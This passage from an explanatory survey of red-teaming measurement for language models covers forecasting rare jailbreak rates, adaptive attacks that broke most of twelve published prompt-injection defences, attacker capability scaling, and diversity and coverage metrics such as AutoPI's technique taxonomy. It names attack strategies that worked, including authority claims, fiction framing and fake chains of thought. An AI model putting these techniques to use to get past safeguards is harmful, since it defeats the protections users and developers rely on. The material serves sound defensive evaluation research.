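They begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the harmful behaviour. A query that fails once may still have a probability of one in 10,000, and this says more than a bare "failed". The method then concentrates on the worst queries:

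1. It converts each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
2. It takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line relating the score to log *n*, where the score at *n* is the one that only one query in *n* exceeds.
3. It extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of failure above 10^(−6) and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000, even though a test of 1,000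 queries would probably have shown no failures.

The chance that at least one of *n* different queries draws a harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

To test the method, the researchers had a helpful-only Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by even more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

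Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick to calculate from token probabilities. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key word, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time that the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

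Red-teamers can also use the forecasts right away to help choose between a cheap attacker model and a better one that costs at least ten times as much per query. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when attackers who don't adapt send many more of the same kind of query. Their method can't predict what will happen once somebody changes the attack.

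### Refining an attack or starting again

An attacker with 100 queries can make 100 separate attempts or use each reply to improve the next attempt. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches on direct injections, using an ordinary helpful-only model as the attacker and a GPT-5-series model as the target. The attacker succeeded on more test cases when it learned from earlier replies, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

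The comparison gives each attacker the same number of queries to the target, which is the right measure if those queries are the main expense or if an attack might be detected. But a sequential attacker has to read its earlier attempts, so it may use more computing power per query. Because each of its attempts depends on the previous ones, the formula for independent attempts can't predict its results.

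Sequential search can also get stuck. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but its success rate usually stopped rising after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers suspected that several separate searches would use the remaining queries better than one long search. The most efficient attacker probably refines each idea for a while, then starts over with another.

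### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the best evidence of how much a determined, adaptive attacker changes a defence's score. Its 14 authors, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack suited to each one, gave it plenty of computing power, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

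They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email and a calendar reads text containing an injection. A language model proposed injections, received the agent's response and a score for each, and tried to improve on the best. Like Rainbow Teaming, the search kept its candidates in a grid to preserve variety. The table covers the seven of these defences that can be added to any model. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so the table omits those results.

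| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after outside text) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
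| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (reruns the agent with a different request and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

In the top row, where GPT-5 Mini had no defence, it resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks would have concluded that the model was secure.

The other defences did no better. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train a model to resist attacks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers on 100% of harmful requests and StruQ in every case tested. The search beat MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, though only 2% of fixed attacks had worked. RPO, a specially optimised safety prompt, failed 98% of the time. The trained attacker also got past Data Sentinel, which checks incoming text with a hidden test question, and redirected the model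 to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

One objection is that the attackers had unrealistic help. They could see the classifiers' confidence scores, for example, and the trained attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper. The results for MELON suggest that such help matters but isn't essential. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with full information.

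The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the paper's overall conclusion. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate from 75% to less than 50%, which helps against an attacker with a limited budget. The researchers believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, from 72% to 54% on GPT-5 Mini and from 74% to 39% on Gemini.

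### Comparing people with an automated search

More than 500 people took part in the competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and a single success counted for the whole group. The automated search had one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. A fairer comparison is with the three people who each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that in October 2025 one run of a good automated search was roughly as effective as a strong individual, and that a large group of people was more effective than either.

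Success rates per attempt are even harder to compare. A program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few, and many attempts in a public competition come from beginners or from people resubmitting the same text. Success rates in the competition were sometimes higher with a defence than without one. On one task, 9.3% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard classifier and 23.8% succeeded with it. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people may have improved between them, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that the classifier helped the attackers.

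### Does a stronger attacker matter more than a larger budget?

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues varied the attacker instead of the number of attempts. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models using PAIR, TAP and two other methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so that an attacker wouldn't score poorly just because it had declined to take part.

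The measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If *A* is the attacker's score and *T* the target's, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

*δ* = log(*A* / (1 − *A*)) − log(*T* / (1 − *T*)),

and for the median target the predicted success rate per request is

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.73*δ* − 0.79))).

When the attacker and target have equal scores, the success rate is about 31%. It rises to about 71% if the attacker scores 0.8 and the target 0.6, and falls to about 8% if those scores are reversed. Twenty-five attempts by a weak attacker can therefore be much less effective than 25 by a strong one. A better judge inside the attack loop helped pick out the best of the 25 attempts but hardly changed whether any of them succeeded.

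Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. Their forecast represents a person by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which poorly describes an expert who learns new techniques and uses software. Attackers with high scores on the test's social-science sections did best, so persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. Four early Llama models were also much harder to attack than the forecast's formula predicted from their scores, probably because they had heavier safety training.

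Training can make an attacker stronger without making it generally smarter, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not capture this. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and outperformed it with the same number of queries. Testing with an untrained attacker, even one with a very large budget, may therefore be a poor guide to what a trained attacker could do.

### What finding nothing can establish

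Red-teamers often report that they found no successful attack of some kind, as Anthropic did after about 3,000 hours of attacks on its prototype classifiers. A result like this puts an upper limit on how easy such attacks are to find. If attackers find them at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting this chance to 5% gives

*λ* = −log(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*.

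If attackers find no jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate of discovery is about one per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. Finding nothing is therefore compatible with a jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours of work to find, which is one week's work for 25 full-time attackers.

The calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a success, but skilled attackers are more likely to succeed. If only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the test contains 300 useful hours, and the limit for a capable attacker rises to one success per 100 hours. Adding thousands of hours from beginners would make the published total look better without changing this limit.

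An attacker's later hours can also be more productive than the early ones. Anthropic's 3,000 hours came from 183 people, an average of about 16 hours each. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of continuous work, few of them would have got far enough to find it. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where a trained attacker's early prompts against Data Sentinel all failed. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly turned them into a reliable attack. Anyone who had stopped the test early would have recorded no successes and calculated a reassuringly low upper limit on the attack's success rate.

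### Expert time as a measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a model, which avoids mixing beginners with specialists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also says that finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long on the later of two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) says that the findings draw on two years of testing.

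In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. The improvement covers a narrow area. Davies said that on one model, breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A developer that advertises the 5-hour figure is describing the part of the model it has worked hardest to protect.

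Davies credited the gains to effort and investment, not to more capable models. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). This seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found a strong relationship (R² = 0.83) after leaving out the four Llama models. The difference may be due to the attackers, since a capable target can detect a weaker language model's tricks, but that may not help it much against an expert. Developers also add classifiers to the systems they release, which can make a model much harder to jailbreak without changing its capability score.

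Expert time is also hard to estimate, because luck has a large effect on how long a search takes. If success is equally likely in every hour, a single search that took 7 hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. With only one search on each model, even a 42-fold difference would barely be enough to rule out chance. Repeated searches by separate teams would give a much better estimate, but experts are scarce, and a team that has already broken a model can't search it again without knowing what worked.

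After an expert has spent 7 hours finding a jailbreak, other people can copy it in seconds. The time needed to find one is therefore most informative about attackers who have to work alone.

The institute's later results are mixed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final version worked because of a configuration problem. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the institute had tested Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. That would end the institute's run of successes against every system it tested, but the claim comes from the developer, and a failed search shows only that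 an expert would need more time than the testers spent.

### Known and unknown kinds of attack

With a large enough budget, a developer can test an attack method it already has to estimate a low success rate precisely, forecast how often the method will work at a larger scale, and check whether a repair still holds when the attacker refines its attempts. The results apply to the method, target and range of requests tested.

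Running more attempts with one method doesn't test other methods, and a new method can help more than a huge increase in attempts. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 randomly altered attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined the random changes with another known technique, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, they needed 274. Their forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts were accurate for random changes alone, but couldn't have predicted this reduction.

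Automated search doesn't reliably supply such ideas. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search tried many disguises, formats and languages without human guidance, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. GPT-Red's fake chains of thought show that a trained attacker can find a strong idea by itself, so more training may lead to new kinds of attack as well as better versions of known ones. But however many attacks fail, one that nobody has tried could still have a high success rate. GPT-5.6's failure rate of 0.05% against GPT-Red would remain a correct measurement even if someone found a trick that worked every time.

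## How can a developer tell how varied its attacks are and what they have missed?

Diversity is how much the attacks a developer has found differ from one another. Coverage is the share of a predefined list that those attacks reach. The list sets out what testers could have found, such as the categories of harm in a safety policy or the known ways of writing a prompt injection. Attacks can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, twenty different tricks for getting help with one forbidden subject are diverse but cover few harms.

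### Five measures and an example

Researchers use five main measures:

- Embedding distance is the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so two identical texts are 0 apart.
- The number of distinct strategies comes from labelling each attack and counting the different labels.
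- Entropy over strategies also reflects how evenly the attacks divide among them. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and *e*^*H* is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same entropy.
- Filled archive cells are the combinations of harm and attack style for which the developer has a working attack, as in Rainbow Teaming's grid.
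- The share of policy categories broken is the share of forbidden subjects on which attacks succeed.

Suppose two attackers make 2,000 attempts each. The first succeeds 1,000 times, using two strategies equally often across all ten harms in the developer's policy. The second succeeds 50 times, using each of ten strategies once on each of five harms. The developer's list contains 20 strategies, so its archive has 200 cells. Suppose also that the embeddings of two attacks are 0.1 apart if they share a strategy and 0.5 apart if they don't.

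| Measure | 1,000 attacks, two strategies | 50 attacks, ten strategies |
|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Distinct strategies | 2 | 10 |
| Entropy over strategies | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Archive cells filled | 10% | 25% |
| Policy categories broken | 100% | 50% |

The larger set shows that every part of the policy is vulnerable, but the smaller set is probably more useful for repairing the model. A developer who defended against only the two strategies in the larger set would leave at least eight others working. Fifty examples are too few for most training runs, but a language model can write more of each kind.

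Each measure can mislead. If 41 of the 50 attacks used one strategy and the other nine strategies appeared once each, the count would still be ten, but the entropy would fall to 0.87, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common strategies. Embedding distance hardly changes once there are more than a few strategies. In this example, a large set of attacks with 100 equally common strategies would score 0.50, barely more than the set with ten.

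Attackers can also inflate embedding distance without trying anything new. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier research in which attackers rewarded for diversity changed the case of letters and added irrelevant prefixes. Strategy labels are less vulnerable to this because such edits don't change the strategy, but the labels depend on who assigns them and how finely the list divides the attacks.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

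Suppose an attacker knows two tricks that work 60% and 40% of the time, and uses the better one with probability *q*. Its expected reward per attack is 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. A modest advantage therefore makes it best to use only one trick, even though the other still works and the developer would like to know about it.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows the narrowing. In the simplest version of this penalty, with weight *β*, the best policy gives each trick a share proportional to

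(original share) × *e*^(*s*/*β*),

where *s* is the trick's success rate. If the attacker started by using both tricks equally and *β* is 0.1, it should end up using the better one about 88% of the time. If *β* is 0.005, the weaker trick practically disappears. Training usually stops before it reaches this point, but it moves in that direction.

Chance makes the problem worse, because an attacker that rarely uses a trick has few opportunities to earn rewards with it and may drop a good trick before trying it enough. Training the defender at the same time should help, because the defender learns to resist the favourite trick and the others become more rewarding. But by then the attacker may have almost stopped using them.

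Choosing a search by its success rate can favor one that finds fewer vulnerabilities, as in a comparison that Damianakis and Psounis cite from a red-teaming system called ASPIRE. A search that only refined successful attacks had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 unique vulnerabilities and the exploring search found 81. Each unique vulnerability is a different combination of consequence, method and setting.

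### Two Microsoft experiments on lost diversity

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) explored how well group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works for training an attacker and a defender together. GRPO is an algorithm that favours attacks scoring above their group's average. The researchers call their system AdvGRPO.

The researchers first trained the attacker alone, on single messages and then on conversations of several turns. They then alternated between updating the attacker and updating a defender. One of the attacker's rewards measured how fully the defender's answer fulfilled the harmful request. Another measured whether the attacker's prompts were coherent, stayed on the subject and followed an assigned strategy. The defender received rewards for resisting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones helpfully.

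The attackers became effective, and their attacks often worked on models they had not trained against, but GRPO tended to make the attacks much less varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published techniques for keeping a model's output varied under GRPO, and neither solved the problem. One possible reason is that an attacker can vary its wording while using the same strategy. None of the rewards they describe favored new strategies.

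Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, repeated the experiment with different models and measured the loss of diversity in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). The attacker was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. The only reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure.

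After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. Tava compared their embeddings with those of the untrained attacker's attacks on the same requests, using a measure called Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*_b(*u*) / Σ *d*_b(0).

Here *d*_b(*u*) is the average cosine distance between the attacks written for request *b* after *u* updates, and *d*_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training. Only attacks on the same request are compared, because differences between requests would otherwise make the attacker look more varied than it is.

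Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds. In the table, the success rate is the share of the 26 requests on which the first attack worked against the original, untrained defender.

| Run | ADR after 4 rounds | ADR after 8 rounds | ADR after 12 rounds | Success rate before training | Success rate after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
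| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

The attackers thus kept 61–63% of their initial diversity while becoming far more successful. Diversity didn't fall steadily. In Run 2, ADR rose to 1.66 after two updates, so someone who measured it only then would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

Results on the other measures are less uniform. Tava sorted the successful training attacks into seven families of strategy. In Run 1, 79% of the final successes came from one family, which presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical. Run 3 lost over a third of its embedding diversity but did not settle on one strategy. The fiction family supplied only 32% of its final successes, another supplied 30%, and two more supplied most of the rest. The run's entropy, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, stayed between 0.60 and 0.71 throughout.

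Longer attacks account for part of that loss. The average attack in Run 3 roughly doubled in length, and even the untrained attacker's longer texts had more similar embeddings than its short ones. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADRs rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The attacks probably also became more alike within each family, since the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

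The experiment confirms that diversity can fall sharply in this kind of training, but it doesn't show what caused the fall. Tava didn't compare the results with runs that used a fixed defender or a different reward. He also stopped after seeing the diversity scores drop below his threshold, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and nobody tested whether a defender trained on the narrower attacks was worse at resisting other attacks.

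### Training against many defenders

OpenAI met the same problem in early self-play with a single defender and responded by training GPT-Red against a population of them. An attacker that faces only one defender gains nothing by learning more than one trick. If there were nine defenders and one trick worked on only three of them, an attacker that always used it would succeed a third of the time. An attacker that identified which defender it was facing and chose a trick to suit could succeed nearly every time.

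This works only if the defenders have different weaknesses, because a trick that breaks all nine would still be the attacker's best choice. That could happen, since Wallace and colleagues report that the fake chain of thought worked reliably on a wide range of models. Self-play reduces the risk because defenders still in training can learn to resist such a trick, though past models that stay fixed can't.

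In OpenAI's early test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which is good evidence that the attacks differed between defenders. It is much weaker evidence of variety against a single defender, which OpenAI also wants, because an attacker with only one trick for each defender could produce the same result. A single trick with its details adjusted to each model might also fail to transfer. For variety within a single exercise, Wallace and colleagues rely on "qualitative inspection", meaning that people read the attacks and judged them diverse. They publish no diversity score, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the variety of GPT-Red's attacks with that of Tava's attackers or check whether later versions are becoming less varied.

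A developer can also reward novelty directly. OpenAI's earlier diversity reward compared the style of each attack's embedding, while the newer reward that Damianakis and Psounis trace to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits new techniques rather than new wordings. Techniques are the right thing to reward, but the developer needs a rule for deciding when two attacks use different ones. Damianakis and Psounis say that Google has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the reward works.

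### Counting the policies an attacker can break

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, defines coverage in terms of a developer's safety policy. Its attacker receives only the description of a forbidden category and can ask for anything that falls under it, so that it isn't limited to a fixed list of forbidden requests.

They use the 14 categories of harm in Meta's Llama Guard policy and the eight languages that Llama supports, which makes 112 combinations. For each one, the attacker writes 10,000 prompts. The coverage score is

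Coverage = (1/*PL*) Σ_p Σ_l 1[*x*_(p,l) > *N*],

where *P* is the number of categories, *L* the number of languages and *x*_(p,l) the number of unique successful prompts for category *p* in language *l*. The bracketed term is 1 if that number exceeds *N*, which Hu and colleagues set at 1,000, and 0 otherwise. A prompt is unique if it shares few enough two-word sequences with every earlier success. If the attacker passed the threshold in 56 of the 112 combinations, coverage would be 50%.

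Hu and colleagues also measure diversity and fidelity separately. For diversity, they take 1,000 successful prompts in each combination, group their embeddings into clusters and count the topics. For fidelity, they measure how closely the prompts resemble what real users type. Coverage, diversity and fidelity can conflict when the budget is fixed. An attacker can raise its coverage by reusing one very effective trick, which lowers diversity, or by using phrases that no real user would write, which lowers fidelity. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will fail in ordinary use.

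The basic version of their attacker uses no human-written strategies. It generates thousands of prompts, tries each one five times on a small open model, and keeps those that draw a harmful answer every time. To increase variety, it generates the second half of the prompts from an earlier success and an instruction to choose another topic. Another version trains the attacker to prefer its more successful prompts, after removing near-duplicates so that the most common tricks don't dominate.

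The basic version succeeded on 99.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, as judged by GPT-4. Both targets are old, and HarmBench fixes the requests in advance, so these figures are weak evidence of coverage. Hu and colleagues also report that training the attacker can improve coverage, diversity and fidelity together.

Their coverage score measures something narrower than its name suggests. It counts a category only if more than 1,000 of the 10,000 attacks on it succeed, so a category where 900 different prompts produce harmful answers scores the same as one where none do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can mean either a better attacker or a less safe target. A perfectly safe model would score zero however thoroughly it was tested, so a developer should also publish how many attempts it made in each category.

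### Counting the techniques that work

A list of harms doesn't show whether an attacker used different techniques to cause them. AutoPI, the system that Damianakis and Psounis built at the University of Southern California, measures coverage of techniques instead. It uses their earlier taxonomy, PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how attackers construct the text. PIAtlas has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One class covers faking the text's source, and another covers applying social pressure.

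AutoPI first tries a standard injection. It then has a language model write one new injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If these fail, a judge model diagnoses what went wrong, and the attacker rewrites each one up to three times. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. Coverage is the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one successful injection anywhere in the benchmark.

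Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other adaptive attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacker with reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. The last column below compares the attackers using the same amount of computing, but the coverage figures come from longer runs for the competing systems.

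| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, only refining the standard injection | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios relied heavily on one idea, a claim of authority, which appeared in over 99% of its successful injections. The two AutoPI rows also show that the choice of search matters even when the software and models stay the same.

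PIAtlas supplied both the instructions for AutoPI's attacks and the list used to score them, which could have given AutoPI a wide lead by design. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each injection from its text alone, without naming the attacker that wrote it. They also compared samples of equal size, since a larger set of successes has more chances to include a rare technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI still led, but by much less than in the full counts. It covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill.

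Embedding distance, which doesn't use the taxonomy, gave a more mixed result. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in scenarios where the standard injection failed. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's when measured with one embedding model and more varied when measured with another.

AutoPI's abstract reports between 25% and 400% higher coverage of classes against Claude Haiku 5.5, but these percentages come from small counts. AutoPI's successes covered five classes, compared with four, two and one for the other attackers, and each attacker had broken only four to six scenarios. On a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill covered more techniques than AutoPI in samples of equal size.

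Covering more techniques matters because a model is only as safe as its weakest point, meaning the class of attack it resists least often. If a developer tests only some classes, the lowest resistance rate it finds will be either correct or too high. A model that resists 95% and 90% of attacks in two tested classes but 40% in an untested one will look 90% robust.

Fixes can also miss whole types of attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that, in ASPIRE's tests, three published defences each eliminated between 7.3% and 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities, but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked. They didn't train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so they haven't shown that its wider coverage would produce a more robust model than its rivals' narrower but more successful attacks.

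### How the length of the list changes the result

A coverage figure depends on how many techniques the taxonomy lists. AutoPI's 31 techniques are 91% of the current taxonomy, but if researchers added six new techniques and AutoPI made none of them work, its coverage would fall to 78% even though the attacker hadn't changed. Dividing techniques too coarsely can make testing look nearly complete, and dividing them very finely can make it impossible to finish.

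In an extreme example, *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the bank Capital One, combines about 50,000 harmful requests with 13,000 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet. Pairing one request with two tactics allows more than 8 trillion combinations, so an experiment with 10,000 attempts covers about one in 800 million of them.

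Zymet and colleagues therefore used a small neural network to choose promising combinations. In each trial, it scored 500 random candidates and picked one, using embeddings so that success with one combination would raise the scores of similar ones. Against Llama 3 70B, random selection succeeded on 8.8% of attempts. The network succeeded on 15.5% when set to explore widely and on 45.0% when set to exploit what had already worked. The researchers also claim better diversity than random selection, measured by the number of different requests used and the similarity of the embeddings.

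The percentage of combinations tried is useless as a target in a space this large. A developer can instead group requests and tactics into broader categories and report its coverage of those, as long as it also reports how many attempts each category received.

### Languages and harms missing from the list

A developer could test for every harm on its list and still miss a serious problem that nobody had listed. Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher, calls this the "threat-model coverage gap" in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. He accepts that automated attackers beat people at searching a fixed set of harms. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that human evaluators are becoming unnecessary, because searching a fixed set more thoroughly doesn't reveal what is missing from it.

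He gives examples from other fields. Cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, but Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud found that almost all of it came from errors in implementation, deployment and human procedures. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, had been calibrated mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, the tests worked for what they covered, but better versions of the same tests would not have found the problem.

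Gaikwad argues that the gaps in AI safety tests follow a pattern, because the people who write the tests mostly work in English and assume American or British law and Western institutions. Slang, local euphemisms and political references can carry a harmful meaning that English-speaking testers and machine translation both miss.

Gaikwad acknowledges that it helps when developers learn about these harms after release and add them to their tests. But a harm enters the process only if someone reports it in a place the developer monitors, and the main incident databases rely largely on English-language news. Faster updates therefore do little for people whose reports never reach the developer.

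He tested part of the argument on Llama 3.1 8B. Software translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a classifier labelled the replies. None of the English requests drew an unsafe reply, but 35 of the 375 translated ones (9.3%) did. The rate ranged from 6.7% to 10.7% across the five languages.

This is reasonable, though imperfect, evidence that an English-only test can miss failures in other languages. No native speaker checked the replies, so some of those counted as failures may be classifier errors. Gaikwad's significance test (*p* = 0.0013) also treats the 375 translated requests as independent, although they are 75 requests, each translated into five languages. Testing each language separately gives much weaker evidence. For Tagalog, which had five failures against none in English, the same kind of test gives a *p* of about 0.03.

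The experiment doesn't test his larger claim that automation can't find missing kinds of harm, because every request came from HarmBench's existing list. Once somebody had decided to include other languages, an automated process on one computer found the failures in about two hours. Jailbreak-Zero includes eight languages in its definition of coverage, and AutoRedTeamer adds attack methods from new research papers. Automated systems can therefore extend their own lists to some degree, but the additions come from material that people have written.

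Gaikwad says he would be proved wrong if, for example, an automated attacker started from an English-centred list of harms and found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. He proposes scoring red-teaming separately on how efficiently it searches the stated list and how quickly it adds harms that nobody had listed. Bug bounties and competitions could help find unlisted harms, but only if the organisers let participants choose the harm as well as the attack.

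### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because a survey of a forest never finds them all. They estimate the number they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. If many species appear once, there are probably others that the survey missed by chance. One common estimator, called Chao1, is

*Ŝ* = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of species observed, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. A related formula, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species at about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of animals seen so far.

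To use these formulas in red-teaming, a developer would treat each successful attack as an animal and each strategy as a species. Suppose 50 successful attacks use ten strategies, of which four appear once and two twice. Chao1 estimates at least 14 strategies in total, and the chance that the next success will use a new one is about 8%.

These estimates depend on assumptions that red-teaming often breaks. Each attack has to be an independent draw from the same source, but an adaptive attacker copies what worked and changes as it learns. The target also has to stay the same. The labels have to be accurate, because a mislabelled attack can look like a new strategy that appeared once and so raise the estimate. Above all, the formulas can't account for a strategy that the attacker has no chance of producing.

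Tava's figures show how wrong these estimates can be. Before training, the attackers in the three runs had 20 successes in total, from three families of strategy. One family had appeared once and none exactly twice. The version of Chao1 for such cases gives an estimate of three families in total, and Good–Turing gives a 5% chance that the next success will come from a new family. By the last three rounds of attacks, about three-quarters of successes came from families that were not among those 20. The sample was tiny and the requests differed, but training had also changed which attacks the models wrote.

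A developer also can't safely assume that it has found every weakness when new discoveries stop. When AutoPI only refined its standard injection, it found 20 working techniques by the hundredth attempt and no more in about 500 further attempts per scenario. When it tried every sub-technique, it found 24 by the hundredth attempt and eventually reached 31.

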